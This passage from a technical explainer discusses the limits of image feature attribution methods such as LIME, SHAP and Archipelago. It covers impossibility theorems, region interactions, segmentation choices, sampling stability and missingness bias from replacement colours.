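| D | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0 | score rises |

The region has the same weight for A, B and C, but each responds differently to brightening. A and D behave identically near the original image, but the region has a weight of 0.5 for A and none for D.

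*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that this problem affects a whole family of methods. A feature attribution method gives each feature of an input a number, and the paper's main theorem applies to methods that are complete and linear. Completeness, which is called efficiency for Shapley values, means that the numbers add up to the difference in score between the input and a baseline.

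An attribution method is linear, in their sense, if it meets a condition on classifiers whose score is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature. Each feature must get the same attribution as it would if its own function were the whole classifier. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

The theorem also requires two conditions. First, the question must concern a range of values around the feature's current value, and the baseline must place some probability outside that range. If the baseline is a single black image, for instance, black must lie outside the range. Second, the class of possible classifiers must be rich enough to contain functions that behave in any chosen way inside the range and are piecewise linear outside it. ReLU neural networks of reasonable size meet this second condition.

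Now take any two behaviours that the score might show within the range, such as rising and falling. A user sees the attribution and decides between them by some rule. Let specificity be the probability that the rule correctly settles on "rising", for the rising classifier on which it does worst, and let sensitivity be the corresponding probability for "falling". For every possible rule,

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}.$$

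Tossing a coin without looking at the attribution gives equality, with 0.5 on both sides. For any behaviour near the image and any attribution value, the proof constructs a classifier that has both. In the table, A and B are a pair of such classifiers, one for "rising" and one for "falling".

Users therefore cannot conclude from a positive attribution that increasing the feature would raise the score, or from a zero attribution that the score is insensitive to it, though they often make both inferences. Bilodeau and colleagues cite an example of the second, an analysis of clinical trials in which researchers took Shapley values close to zero as a sign that an eligibility criterion had no effect on the measured survival outcome.

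LIME does not meet the theorem's conditions. Its weights on a sum of separate functions are linear as the theorem requires, apart from the ridge penalty, but they are not complete. For a shape that spans three regions, the weights add up to 0.75 in the large-bandwidth limit, while completeness requires 1. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore list LIME among the methods their theorem does not cover. But the version they define and test adds Gaussian noise to the image's pixel values instead of masking regions, so it estimates a local slope.

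The masking version fares no better than SHAP here, because the proof uses only classifiers whose score is a sum of separate functions. With one function $f_j$ for each region, the score of a masked image is linear in the on/off vector, and LIME without its penalty returns

$$\beta_j = f_j(x_j) - f_j(\bar{x}_j).$$

A complete and linear method gives exactly this value when the baseline is the replacement image. The proof's counterexamples to SHAP therefore apply to LIME as well, even though LIME fails the completeness condition on other classifiers. The same formula shows that, for such a sum, the weight is the effect of swapping the region for its replacement, but the weight doesn't support conclusions about other changes.

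The theorem's practical importance is less clear, because it concerns the worst classifier in a large class, and training may rarely produce one like it. Bilodeau and colleagues offer two kinds of evidence that the problem is common. They prove that, for a very simple family of one-variable functions with a random coefficient, the sign of a complete and linear attribution disagrees with the sign of the slope at least a quarter of the time. They also ran experiments on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10, using ten networks per dataset and 20 test images per network. They varied single pixels by up to a tenth of their range and checked whether attributions predicted the presence or direction of the effect. Every method was close to random guessing on these images, including plain gradients and the Gaussian version of LIME. On tabular data, the gradient and LIME sometimes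 did much better than chance.

The image experiments used ten individual pixels per picture, and a single pixel rarely has much influence on a convolutional network. The experiments don't measure how well weights on whole superpixels would predict the effect of a moderate change to a region.

They advise choosing the question first and then querying the classifier about it directly. Someone who wants to know whether brightening a region raises the score can brighten it and check. This takes many queries when several features may change at once. They calculate that about 20,000 queries can detect whether a classifier responds to a ten-pixel watermark, with a sensitivity above 90% and no false alarms. The calculation assumes a 5% change in pixel values, a change of more than 1% in the score and a limit on how steeply the score can vary. The number of queries grows exponentially with the number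 of features.

### Two regions that act together

The classifiers in the last table each depend on one region, so a sum over regions represents them perfectly. Additivity becomes a restriction when the effect of one region depends on whether another is visible. Two regions are enough to show this. They give four masked images, which all count equally at large bandwidth. $f(10)$ denotes the score when only the first region is visible. Three classifiers serve as examples: the first scores 1 when both regions are visible, the second when at least one is visible, and the third when both or neither are visible. The third could be a symmetry check that accepts a face with two earrings or none.

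| Classifier | $f(00)$ | $f(10)$ | $f(01)$ | $f(11)$ | Weights | Intercept | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both needed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2, 1/2 | −1/4 | 2/3 |
| Either suffices | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/4 | 2/3 |
| Both or neither | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0, 0 | 1/2 | 0 |

The surrogate gives each region a weight of 1/2 in two earlier examples, the shape detector of Garreau and Mardaoui with a shape in two regions and the guitar classifier that accepts the neck or the body. For the shape detector, the surrogate's four scores are −1/4, 1/4, 1/4 and 3/4. Each is off by 1/4, so the squared errors sum to 1/4. The total variation is 3/4, which gives an $R^2$ of 2/3. For the guitar classifier, the errors have the same size and the opposite sign.

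A user who sees the two highlighted regions cannot tell whether hiding one of them would undo the classification or leave it unchanged. The surrogate predicts a drop of 1/2 in both cases, while the true drops are 1 and 0. Reporting $R^2$ does not help, because it is the same in both cases. Only the intercept differs, and the usual picture of the top regions omits it. Shapley values have the same problem, since with two regions they equal LIME's weights at large bandwidth.

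For the both-or-neither classifier, each region raises the score when the other is visible and lowers it by the same amount when the other is hidden. These effects cancel, so both weights are zero even though the score depends only on these two regions. The linear surrogate's $R^2$ is also 0, and reporting it would at least warn the user. Ribeiro and colleagues accepted that a linear surrogate may have no faithful explanation when the classifier is highly non-linear around the image, and they proposed estimating the fit and showing it to the user.

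One more number per pair would separate the three cases. With $z_1$ and $z_2$ as the on/off values, the scores are exactly

$$z_1 z_2, \qquad z_1 + z_2 - z_1 z_2, \qquad 1 - z_1 - z_2 + 2 z_1 z_2.$$

The coefficient of the product $z_1 z_2$ is 1, −1 and 2 in the three cases. It equals $f(11) - f(10) - f(01) + f(00)$, which is zero whenever the two effects add. The number of product terms grows quickly with the number of regions. A picture with 72 regions has 2,556 pairs and 59,640 triples, and a formula that can represent every possible classifier on the masked copies needs $2^{72}$ coefficients, while LIME's surrogate has 73.

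Whether two regions interact also depends on the scale of the score. Suppose a network's raw score is $-6 + 4z_1 + 4z_2$ and a logistic function turns it into a probability. The probability is then about 0.002 with both regions hidden, 0.12 with one visible and 0.88 with both visible. On the probability scale, it looks much as if both regions are needed, even though each adds 4 to the raw score whether or not the other is visible.

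### How large the error of a sum can become

You, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Sum-of-Parts*, studied how the error of an additive explanation grows with the number of features. Their subject is networks that compute a prediction as a sum of contributions, but their bounds hold for any assignment of one number $\alpha_i$ to each feature, and hence for weights on regions. For a set $S$ of features they define

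$$\text{InsErr}(S) = \left| f(S) - f(\emptyset) - \sum_{i \in S} \alpha_i \right|,$$

$$\text{DelErr}(S) = \left| f(\text{all}) - f(\text{all} \setminus S) - \sum_{i \in S} \alpha_i \right|.$$

The insertion error compares the effect of adding $S$ to a blank input with the sum of the weights in $S$, and the deletion error does the same for removing $S$ from the full input. Unlike the insertion and deletion areas of Petsiuk et al., these errors depend on the size of the weights as well as their order. You et al. sum the errors over all $2^d$ subsets and look for the weights that minimize the total.

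They do this for two score functions. The deletion result covers a product of all $d$ features, which acts as a detector that needs every region. The insertion result covers a sum of two products, each over two thirds of the features, with one third of the features appearing in both. In both cases, finding the best weights is a linear program, and by the theorems, any admissible solution of its dual problem gives a lower bound on the total error. The theorems don't include a formula for how the bound grows, so You and colleagues solved the programs numerically for up to 20 features and fitted exponential curves, in which the total error grows like $e^{0.665d}$ for deletion and $e^{0.198d}$ for insertion. They present both growth rates as conjectures.

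For the product, one can find the minimum by hand. All features play the same role and the total error is convex in the weights, so a single shared weight $a$ is optimal. The total is then $\sum_{k=1}^{d} \binom{d}{k} |1 - ka|$. For even $d$ it is smallest at $a = 2/d$, where it equals

$$\binom{d}{d/2} - 1.$$

With 20 features, the expression equals 184,755, very close to the fitted curve. It grows roughly like $2^d/\sqrt{d}$, so the total grows exponentially, as conjectured.

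But the number of subsets grows even faster, as $2^d = e^{0.693d}$. With 20 features there are 1,048,576 subsets, so the average deletion error per subset is only 0.18. This average shrinks roughly as $0.8/\sqrt{d}$ and is around 0.09 for 72 regions. For the sum of two products, the average insertion error is tiny, because setting all weights to zero already gives a total error of $2 \cdot 2^{d/3}$, which for 18 features is 128 spread over 262,144 subsets. The bounds show that sums over single features cannot be exact on these functions, and that their total error is large because there are so many subsets. They do not support the broader conclusion of You et al. that such sums are fundamentally incapable of modelling high-dimensional data.

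A small average error can, however, hide a large error on an important input. All-zero weights do well on insertion because almost every subset leaves both shapes incomplete and scores 0. You et al. prove that for the single product the total insertion error of these weights is at most 1, and all of it falls on the full input, which is the image the user wants explained. The same weights have a deletion error of 1 for every set of features removed. Conversely, the weights of $2/d$ that are best for deletion have an average insertion error of about 1. For this detector, weights that predict the effect of adding regions to a blank image do not predict the effect of removing regions from the full image.

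Allowing weights on groups of features removes the error. You et al. prove that if the score is a polynomial whose terms involve $m$ different sets of features, then $m$ groups are enough for zero insertion and deletion error. A group contributes only when all its members are present, so inserting the last member adds its contribution and deleting any member removes it. The formulas above give the groups and weights for the three classifiers with two regions. "Both needed" takes one group of two regions with a weight of 1. "Either suffices" takes a weight of 1 for each region and −1 for the pair. The theorem guarantees that suitable groups exist, but $m$ can be as large as $2^d - 1$, and the theorem gives no way to find the groups for an existing classifier.

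You et al. avoid the search by training a new model. For each image, it learns up to 20 groups, each containing a fifth of the patches. It runs an existing network on each group separately and adds up the weighted results, so the sum is an exact account of the new model's prediction. However, the new model is a different classifier, and its groups do not explain what the original network does with the whole image. It is also less accurate, with an error rate of 26.7% on ImageNet-S, compared with 9.7% for the original network.

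### Scoring interactions

Archipelago, which Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu (2020), in *How does this interaction affect me?*, proposed, keeps the original classifier and looks for the regions that interact. For every pair of regions it computes the difference $f(11) - f(10) - f(01) + f(00)$ twice, once with the rest of the picture intact and once with the rest replaced by a neutral baseline. It squares both values, up to a scale factor, and averages them. Pairs with a high value count as interacting. Archipelago then merges overlapping pairs, so that if the eyes interact with the nose and the nose with the mouth, all of them form one set. Finally, each set $I$ gets the score

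$$\phi(I) = f(I) - f(\emptyset),$$

the effect of showing that set alone on the baseline.

The test requires a moderate number of queries. Many pairs share the same masked images, so counting each image once gives $d^2 + d + 2$ queries. For 72 regions that is 5,258, about five times LIME's default of 1,000. Testing even one pair exhaustively would require trying every combination of the other 70 regions.

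For the three classifiers with two regions, the squared differences are 1, 1 and 4, so Archipelago would detect the interaction every time, including in the classifier for which LIME's weights are zero. But the final scores of the pair are 1, 1 and 0. "Both needed" and "either suffices" again look the same, because squaring discards the sign that distinguishes them. Tsang and colleagues deliberately separate the strength of an interaction from its attribution. In their example from text analysis, "bad" and "awful" in the same sentence have a positive interaction, because together they lower the score by less than the sum of their separate effects. A reader who saw a positive number beside "bad, awful" would think the words made the sentence more favourable. The attribution score for the pair is negative, as one would expect. For images, reporting the signed difference next to the score would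 distinguish "both" from "either".

If enough pairs overlap, merging them puts the whole picture into one set. The score of that set, $f(x) - f(\bar{x})$, is correct but does not show which regions affected the output.

Archipelago saves queries by examining each pair of regions only against a complete picture and a blank one. This relies on an assumption by Tsang and colleagues that interactions of more than three features do not depend on a mixture of visible and hidden regions. They consider such dependence unlikely because a neutral baseline should not carry meaning, but classifiers that tolerate partly hidden objects can easily depend on such a mixture. Suppose a classifier recognises a face when any three of five regions are visible. With the other three regions intact, hiding one or both members of a pair leaves the score at 1. On the blank baseline, showing one or both leaves it at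 0. Every pairwise difference is zero, so Archipelago finds no interactions, and it also gives each region on its own a score of 0. LIME at large bandwidth does better, giving all five regions a weight of 0.375, because each region changes the score when exactly two of the other four are visible, which happens in 6 of 16 cases.

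## How much do the segmentation and the random sampling change the explanation?

In the examples so far, the regions were given. But a different segmentation or a different random sample of masked images can change the explanation even if the photograph and the classifier stay the same.

### What the segmentation fixes

LIME gives every pixel in a region the same weight, so if a serial number and the blank paper around it lie in one region, the explanation cannot distinguish their effects. The number of regions also determines how many parameters LIME has to estimate. With $d$ regions, it estimates $d$ weights and an intercept, by default from 1,000 queries whether $d$ is 16 or 300.

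When a classifier computes a weighted sum of pixels and the replacement is a fixed colour, merging two regions adds their weights. Suppose the serial number alone would get 0.30 and the paper around it −0.25. The merged region gets 0.05, so the number probably drops out of the five regions that the user sees. Splitting the number can also hide it. If the algorithm cuts it into six pieces that contribute equally, each piece gets 0.05. The weights shrink even faster when the classifier needs all the pieces at once, as the shape detector does.

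Quickshift, LIME's default segmentation method, treats each pixel as a point in five dimensions, three for colour and two for position. It estimates how densely other points surround each one, then links each point to a nearby point where the density is higher. Each chain of links ends at a local density peak, and pixels whose chains end at the same peak form a superpixel. The user can set the maximum length of a link and the width of the density estimate, but cannot directly choose the number or size of the superpixels.

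SLIC (Simple Linear Iterative Clustering) starts from a number of regions $k$ that the user chooses. Schallner, Rabold and colleagues (2019), in *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME*, describe the steps. For an image of $N$ pixels, the algorithm places $k$ centres on a regular grid with spacing $S = \sqrt{N/k}$ and shifts each one slightly to keep it off edges. It then assigns every pixel to the nearest centre within a window of $2S$ by $2S$ pixels, using the distance

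$$D = \sqrt{d_c^2 + \left(\frac{d_s}{S}\right)^2 m^2},$$

where $d_c$ is the difference in colour and $d_s$ the distance within the picture. Each centre moves to the average colour and position of its pixels, and the assignment repeats until the centres settle. For a picture of 224 by 224 pixels and 49 centres, $S$ is 32 pixels. A large $m$ makes position count for more, and the superpixels approach square tiles. With a small $m$ they follow the colours more closely.

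### A test on scanned documents

Both algorithms suit photographs, where a patch of similar colour often belongs to one object. A printed page consists of black marks on white paper, and its meaningful units are lines, columns and tables. Telnoff and colleagues tested how much this difference matters using a ResNet-50 they had trained on RVL-CDIP, a set of 400,000 greyscale scans in 16 categories. They explained its outputs for invoices, budgets and forms, which look alike and often confuse the network. They masked regions by turning them black and fitted the regression without a penalty.

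They compared nine ways of dividing a page, including Quickshift, SLIC, the boxes that text-recognition software draws around text, a plain grid of 4 by 4 cells, and combinations of text boxes with grid cells covering the rest of the page. The last column of the table is the insertion area minus the deletion area. A random order of regions gets the same area on both tests on average, so a ranking no better than random has a difference of about zero.

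| Regions | Rank correlation between runs | $R^2$ | Insertion | Deletion | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quickshift | 0.432 | 0.389 | 0.080 | 0.073 | 0.007 |
| SLIC | 0.792 | 0.218 | 0.374 | 0.089 | 0.285 |
| Text boxes | 0.933 | 0.557 | 0.764 | 0.031 | 0.733 |
| 4 × 4 grid | 0.975 | 0.508 | 0.589 | 0.126 | 0.463 |
| Text boxes, rest of page as one region | 0.875 | 0.571 | 0.179 | 0.359 | −0.180 |
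| Text boxes and 4 × 4 grid | 0.843 | 0.328 | 0.522 | 0.133 | 0.389 |
| Text boxes and 10 × 10 grid | 0.763 | 0.244 | 0.389 | 0.084 | 0.305 |
| Text boxes and 20 × 10 grid | 0.688 | 0.266 | 0.304 | 0.086 | 0.218 |
| Text boxes and 30 × 10 grid | 0.615 | 0.285 | 0.266 | 0.090 | 0.176 |

LIME's default segmentation, Quickshift, does badly here. Two runs on the same page correlate at only 0.432, and the ranking is hardly better than a random one. Its insertion area is as low as its deletion area of 0.073, which means that the network gives almost any partly blackened page a low score. The low deletion area therefore doesn't show that the ranking is good.

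The plain grid of 16 cells is the most stable, at 0.975, but the text boxes clearly beat it on insertion and deletion. (The paper's text gives the grid a deletion area of 0.389, but its table gives 0.126.) Telnoff and colleagues suggest that a large cell bundles informative marks with uninformative background. Coarse regions make stability easy to achieve. Two half-page regions would rank in the same order in almost every run, but the explanation would show almost nothing about where the evidence is.

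Some of the text boxes' success may also come from leaving most of the page intact, which may have little to do with following the layout. The paper between the boxes is not one of the regions, so presumably it stays white in every masked image. When Telnoff and colleagues added it as a single extra region and left the boxes unchanged, insertion fell from 0.764 to 0.179 and deletion rose from 0.031 to 0.359, which is worse than a random order.

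I would put less trust in the $R^2$ column.

An unpenalised fit with $d$ coefficients reaches an $R^2$ of about $d/(n-1)$ on $n$ samples of noise, which is 0.30 for 300 regions and 1,000 samples. Fine segmentations therefore have an inflated $R^2$ unless it is computed on fresh samples. This could explain why $R^2$ rises from 0.244 to 0.285 as the grid gets finer while the stability falls. Four of the seven layout-based segmentations that Telnoff and colleagues tested have a lower $R^2$ than Quickshift, although they conclude that layout-based regions have substantially higher local fidelity than superpixels.

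They also looked at a known flaw of the dataset. Many RVL-CDIP pages carry an identification code that is typical of their category, and earlier work they cite found that networks rely on these codes in 25% to 50% of predictions. LIME with text boxes ranked the code first on 15 of 60 pages. LIME with SLIC placed it among the top five regions on only 5 of those 15 pages. On the other 10, the code's average rank was about 39, and its worst was 71. Someone who looked only at the top five SLIC regions on those 10 pages would have missed the shortcut.

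Telnoff and colleagues attribute this to superpixels that merge the small code with the surrounding background. They selected the 15 pages by the text-box result, so the comparison leaves out any page where SLIC ranked the code highly and the text boxes did not. They also did not report how far the score falls when only the code is covered, which would have confirmed that the network relied on the code on those pages.

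### Comparisons on photographs and cells

Schallner and colleagues made an early comparison of segmentation algorithms for LIME, using microscope images of blood cells. They trained a ResNet-50 to detect malaria, with a test accuracy of 96.4%, and took 85 infected cells that it classified correctly. For each cell, they measured the Jaccard overlap between LIME's top region and the area that people had marked as relevant. The overlap was 0.52 for Quickshift at its default settings, 0.86 for Felzenszwalb's graph-based algorithm, 0.96 for SLIC and 0.98 for Compact-Watershed, which grows regions outward from seed points.

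These figures measure agreement with people, so an accurate explanation would have a low overlap if the network relied on something else in the image. Schallner and colleagues also tuned the algorithms to maximise this overlap. Tuning alone raised Quickshift from 0.52 to 0.89, a larger gain than the remaining gap between Quickshift and the best algorithm.

Pihlgren and Främling (2024), in *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality*, tested the rankings on the classifier instead. They recombined the components of several explanation methods into more than 300 pipelines, which they ran on 1,000 ImageNet photographs and three networks. Their score, Symmetric Relevance Gain, is the insertion area minus the deletion area, in percent. They used 49 square tiles for one segmentation and 49 starting centres for SLIC, so the two had about the same number of unknowns and differed mainly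 in the shape of their regions.

Replacing the tiles with SLIC raised LIME's average score from 15.0 to 17.4 and KernelSHAP's from 14.6 to 17.5. LIME, KernelSHAP, RISE and a method that averages the drops in score differed by at most 1.2 points when they used the same segmentation. Blending the weights of neighbouring regions at their borders, so that each pixel gets its own value, added another 0.8 points for LIME with SLIC. If a paper compares LIME on one segmentation with another method on a different one, the segmentation may account for most of the difference.

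### Regions from a segmentation model

Knab, Marton and Bartelt (2024), in *Beyond Pixels*, replace the superpixel algorithm with SAM (Segment Anything), a neural network that outlines objects and their parts. Their method, DSEG-LIME, works in five steps:

1. SAM proposes outlines from a grid of 32 by 32 points laid over the picture.
2. DSEG-LIME discards outlines that cover fewer than 500 pixels.
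3. It arranges the rest in a tree, with a door below the car that contains it, and keeps only the top level.
4. It adds pixels outside every outline to the nearest region.
5. It runs ordinary LIME on the result. The user can then ask for a second round, in which the most important objects are split into their parts.

Knab and colleagues compared SAM with SLIC, Quickshift, Felzenszwalb and Watershed on 100 ImageNet photographs, with settings that gave all five a similar number of regions, about 21 on average. An explanation consisted of up to three regions with unusually high weights. Hiding those regions from an EfficientNetB4 network counted as a success for 72 of the 100 photographs with SAM, against 39 with SLIC and 33 with Quickshift. SAM had no such advantage when they kept only those regions, and the network retained its label for 77 photographs with SAM, 74 with SLIC and 79 with Watershed.

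The highlighted area was also somewhat larger with SAM, whose mean compactness was 0.17, against 0.15 for SLIC and 0.12 for the other three. Hiding more of a picture changes a classifier's output more, but the small difference from SLIC is unlikely to account for a gap of 33 photographs. The gap was smaller on other networks, at 16 photographs for ResNet-101, 8 for a vision transformer and 3 for ConvNeXt.

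In a survey, 87 people rated how well explanations matched their intuition and the predicted class. Explanations using SAM regions averaged 4.16 out of 5, and those using the runner-up, Felzenszwalb, averaged 3.25. People are likely to rate outlines of whole objects highly, whatever the classifier does. Knab and colleagues acknowledge that an intuitive explanation need not reflect how the model works, and that SAM may do worse than traditional algorithms where recognizing meaningful features requires specialist knowledge.

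### How many samples are enough

With the regions fixed, the remaining differences between runs come from the random choice of masked images. Garreau and Mardaoui prove that the fitted weights, without a penalty, come within a distance $\epsilon$ of the limit explanation with probability at least $1 - \eta$ once

$$n \gtrsim \max(M, M^2)\,\epsilon^{-2}\,d^7\,e^{4/\nu^2}\,\log\frac{8d}{\eta}.$$

Here $M$ is the largest possible score, which is 1 when the score is a probability, and the formula omits a numerical constant. Doubling the number of regions multiplies $d^7$ by 128. For 72 regions, $d^7$ is about $10^{13}$ and the exponential factor at the default bandwidth is about $6 \times 10^{27}$, so the condition requires more than $10^{40}$ samples, while LIME draws 1,000.

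The theorem states how many samples are certainly enough, and far fewer may do. Garreau and Mardaoui themselves name the dependence on $d$ and $\nu$ as its main limitation. A more realistic figure is easy to derive for a large bandwidth, where all samples count equally. If $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the part of the score that the linear surrogate misses, then for $n$ much larger than $d$ each weight has a standard error of

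$$\text{SE} \approx \frac{2\sigma}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

The squared errors of $d$ weights add up to $4\sigma^2 d/n$, so the number of samples needed for a given overall precision grows in proportion to $d$, not $d^7$.

The same reasoning gives the agreement between two runs. If the surrogate's true fit is $R^2$ and the weights average close to zero, the correlation between the weights from two runs is roughly

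$$\rho \approx \frac{n R^2}{n R^2 + d\,(1 - R^2)}.$$

With 1,000 samples and an $R^2$ of 0.3, this is 0.96 for 16 regions and 0.59 for 300. The coarsest and finest grids in the document study span a similar range, but Telnoff and colleagues varied the number of samples from 100 to 8,000 and don't say how many they used for their table. They found that agreement rises with more samples, and rises faster when there are fewer regions.

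The standard error of a single weight does not contain $d$. This may be why Knab and colleagues found almost no difference between segmentations when they ran LIME 16 times per image and averaged the standard deviations of the weights. The average was 0.010 for SAM regions and 0.011 or 0.012 for the other four segmentations. On ResNet-101, SAM was slightly worse than the others.

In Pihlgren and Främling's experiments, using too few samples reversed the ranking of LIME and RISE. With 50 random samples, LIME scored only 6.8, while RISE, which averages the classifier's scores for the images that show a region, scored 16.0. LIME had to estimate 49 weights and an intercept, so it could fit 50 samples perfectly, including their random variation. With 400 samples, LIME scored 24.1 and RISE 22.9. Using 4,000 or 8,000 samples raised LIME's score only to 25.8. Increasing the number of samples from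 50 to 400 mattered far more than the choice of segmentation or method.

More samples bring the weights closer to their limit but do not change what the limit can represent. For the shape detector with a shape in ten regions, each region's weight is 0.002 in the limit. With 1,000 samples the standard error is also 0.002, so the estimates are too noisy to show the shape. With 100,000 samples the error falls to 0.0002 and all ten regions stand out in every run, but the surrogate's error on the intact image remains large. For the classifier that accepts both regions or neither, the estimates move closer to zero with more samples, but the order of the regions remains random because there is no difference between them.

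### When sample weights are tiny

Tan and colleagues attribute LIME's instability to its closeness weights. They measured the overlap (Jaccard index) between the top 20 regions across ten random seeds, using 100 ImageNet photographs and a ResNet18 network. At a weight bandwidth of 0.25, the index stayed at about 0.4 even with more than 2,000 samples. For an image with 60 regions, two random sets of 20 would have an index of about 0.2.

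They argue that LIME's ridge penalty has a fixed size however small the sample weights are. For balanced samples, the penalty multiplies every coefficient by roughly $W/(W + 4\lambda)$, where $W$ is the sum of the sample weights and $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty, 1 by default. If $W$ is tiny, all coefficients end up close to zero.

With the cosine closeness weight, 1,000 samples have a total weight of about 500, and the penalty shrinks the coefficients by less than 1%. In Tan and colleagues' formula, a sample with $s$ hidden regions has the weight $e^{-16s}$. Among 1,000 samples of a picture with 20 regions, the least masked one typically hides about three, so the total weight is around $10^{-21}$ and the penalty shrinks the coefficients almost to zero. Each further hidden region divides the weight by nine million, so the fit also depends almost entirely on one or two samples,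 which change with the random seed.

This second effect probably does more harm than the penalty, since multiplying all coefficients by the same small number would leave their order intact. Tan and colleagues found that removing the penalty improved stability only slightly, while removing the closeness weights improved it noticeably at small bandwidths.

Their remedy, GLIME-Binomial, builds the closeness weight into the sampling. It draws lightly masked images more often and counts all samples equally, which leads to the same limit as the weighted version. They prove that a number of samples proportional to $d^5 e^{4/\sigma^2}$ is enough for GLIME-Binomial and one proportional to $d^9\,2^{8d} e^{8/\sigma^2}$ is enough for LIME, where $\sigma$ is now the bandwidth. They conclude that GLIME-Binomial converges exponentially faster. But both bounds are only sufficient, so comparing them does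 not establish how many samples LIME actually needs.

In the GLIME experiments, GLIME-Binomial gave stable explanations with 200 to 400 samples. But at a bandwidth of 0.25, its formula keeps each region visible with a probability of $1/(1 + e^{-16})$, or 0.9999999. Applied literally to a picture with 50 regions, the formula would make all 400 samples identical to the unmasked photograph in 99.8% of runs. A regression on identical images gives every region a weight of zero, so those runs would agree perfectly. Stability at this setting is therefore not evidence that the explanation contains any information. At a bandwidth of 1, each region is visible 73% of the time, and the problem disappears.

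A second variant, GLIME-Gauss, adds random noise to the original input instead of masking regions. It was also stable with 200 to 400 samples and needs no replacement image. Its weights estimate a local slope, so greater stability does not make them better estimates of the effect of hiding a region.

### Other stabilised variants

Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021), in *S-LIME*, use hypothesis tests to decide how many samples are needed to select features stably. This addresses sampling noise directly, but Tan and colleagues point out that it can take much more computation. Zhou and colleagues also cite work that divides LIME's uncertainty into three sources: the sampling, the choice of parameters and the variability of the classifier. Drawing more samples reduces only the uncertainty from sampling.

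BayLIME adds prior knowledge about the weights to the regression. SLICE (Bora and colleagues, 2024) removes spurious superpixels and adapts how it alters the image, according to a short description by Knab and colleagues. Removing superpixels reduces the number of unknowns, which should help for the same reason coarser regions do. Altering the image differently also changes what the weights measure, so such a method can be more stable than LIME partly because it estimates a different quantity.

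LIME sometimes returns very small, almost uniform weights and fails to pick out any region. In *Using Stratified Sampling to Improve LIME Image Explanations*, Rashid, Amparore and colleagues (2024) trace this to the purely random choice of masked images. Choosing the masked images more systematically can reduce such failures when they come from an unlucky or lopsided sample. It does not help when the weights would be small and equal even with unlimited samples, as for a shape spread over many regions.

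S-LIME, GLIME and BayLIME improve little on LIME when there are few regions. Knab and colleagues ran all four methods on the same SAM regions with 256 samples, and the weights of each varied by 0.010 between runs.

### Small changes to the image

Even with unlimited samples, LIME can give different explanations for two images that look the same. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola showed this in 2018 by adding Gaussian noise to MNIST digits. The network's probability for the predicted digit barely changed, but the explanations changed considerably, especially for LIME and for occlusion, a method that covers one patch at a time. They then searched for the small change to each of 100 digits that would most alter its explanation, and LIME again stood out most for its instability among the methods they compared.

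They attribute LIME's sensitivity to its sparse explanations made of superpixels. When a superpixel enters or leaves the explanation, hundreds of pixel values can change at once, whereas a gradient map can change one pixel at a time. Noise can also move the borders between superpixels, so that LIME explains the noisy image with a different set of regions.

The classifier also contributes to the differences between explanations. In a test with two-dimensional data, LIME and SHAP gave stable explanations for a linear classifier, but their explanations of a small neural network varied considerably between neighbouring points. One could find out how much each cause contributes by reusing the first image's regions and on/off vectors for the second image. Any remaining difference would then come from the classifier's scores on the two sets of masked images.

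## What should stand in for a region that is removed?

A classifier that takes 224 by 224 pixels needs a value for each one, so a region of an image cannot simply be deleted, as a word can be from a sentence. It has to be replaced with something else. LIME computes a region's weight by comparing the classifier's scores on images altered in this way. The weight measures the effect of losing the region only if the replacement adds no evidence for or against any label.

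Filling a removed region with a flat colour adds evidence to the image. Balasubramanian and Feizi (2022) point out in *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks* that covering an object removes its content, adds a new colour, and creates a new shape outlined by the edge of the patch. All three affect the score, but LIME attributes the whole change to the lost content.

Replacing a region with grey can have large side effects. Agarwal and Nguyen (2019), in *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, report that a ResNet-50 network gave an intact photograph of a freight car a probability of 0.832 for "freight car". The probability fell to 0.391 when they covered part of the car with a grey square, and to 0.003 when they instead greyed out the background and left the car visible.

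### Missingness bias

Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, gave the problem its name and measured it on 10,000 ImageNet photographs. They cut each photograph into 196 squares of 16 by 16 pixels and removed more and more of them. They did this for two networks of similar size:

- ResNet-50 is a convolutional network. It slides small filters across the picture and needs a complete one, so they blacked out the squares.
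- ViT-S is a vision transformer. It turns each square into a token, a list of numbers that also records the square's position, and then processes the tokens as a set. They left out the tokens of the removed squares, so no replacement was necessary.

With half of the squares blacked out, ResNet-50's predictions were concentrated on a few unrelated labels, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. Its label often changed even when the least salient squares were removed first, and once a quarter of the picture was gone, the new labels had little relation to the old ones. The transformer mostly kept its label or switched to a related one. Part of this difference comes from the architecture, because a transformer with blacked-out squares was also much less biased than ResNet-50, though more biased than one with dropped tokens.

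Using the dataset's mean colour, a random colour per image or a random colour per pixel instead gave similar results for ResNet-50. Blurring the squares caused less bias, but it also removes less information. Jain and colleagues could still roughly tell the label of a completely blurred photograph by eye.

They then ran LIME on the squares with eight replacement colours and compared the top-ranked squares for all 28 pairs of colours. For ResNet-50, the lists agreed little more than random lists would. For the transformer with dropped tokens, they agreed perfectly, but only because dropping tokens uses no replacement colour. Some of ResNet-50's disagreement is probably sampling noise, since LIME had to estimate 196 weights from 1,000 samples. If the surrogate's $R^2$ were 0.1, the formula would give a correlation of only 0.36 between two runs with the same colour.

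A second test blacked out the top-ranked squares and checked whether the predicted label changed. For ResNet-50, four rankings did about equally well: its own LIME explanation, that of a ResNet-50 trained from another random seed, that of the transformer, and a random order. This result is as much evidence against the test as against LIME, because black squares changed the label wherever they were placed. When Jain and colleagues retrained ResNet-50 on images with half of the squares blacked out, its own explanation did better than the other rankings, but the retrained network is a different classifier from the original.

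### Later tests

Hiding small scattered squares is close to the worst case for a classifier's accuracy. Balasubramanian and Feizi hid random regions of ImageNet photographs from a ResNet-50 and measured the area under the accuracy curve as the hidden share grew from 0 to 100%. The area was 0.181 with black squares of 16 by 16 pixels and 0.395 with about the same number of black Quickshift superpixels. Filling the regions with grey instead raised these areas to 0.240 and 0.463.

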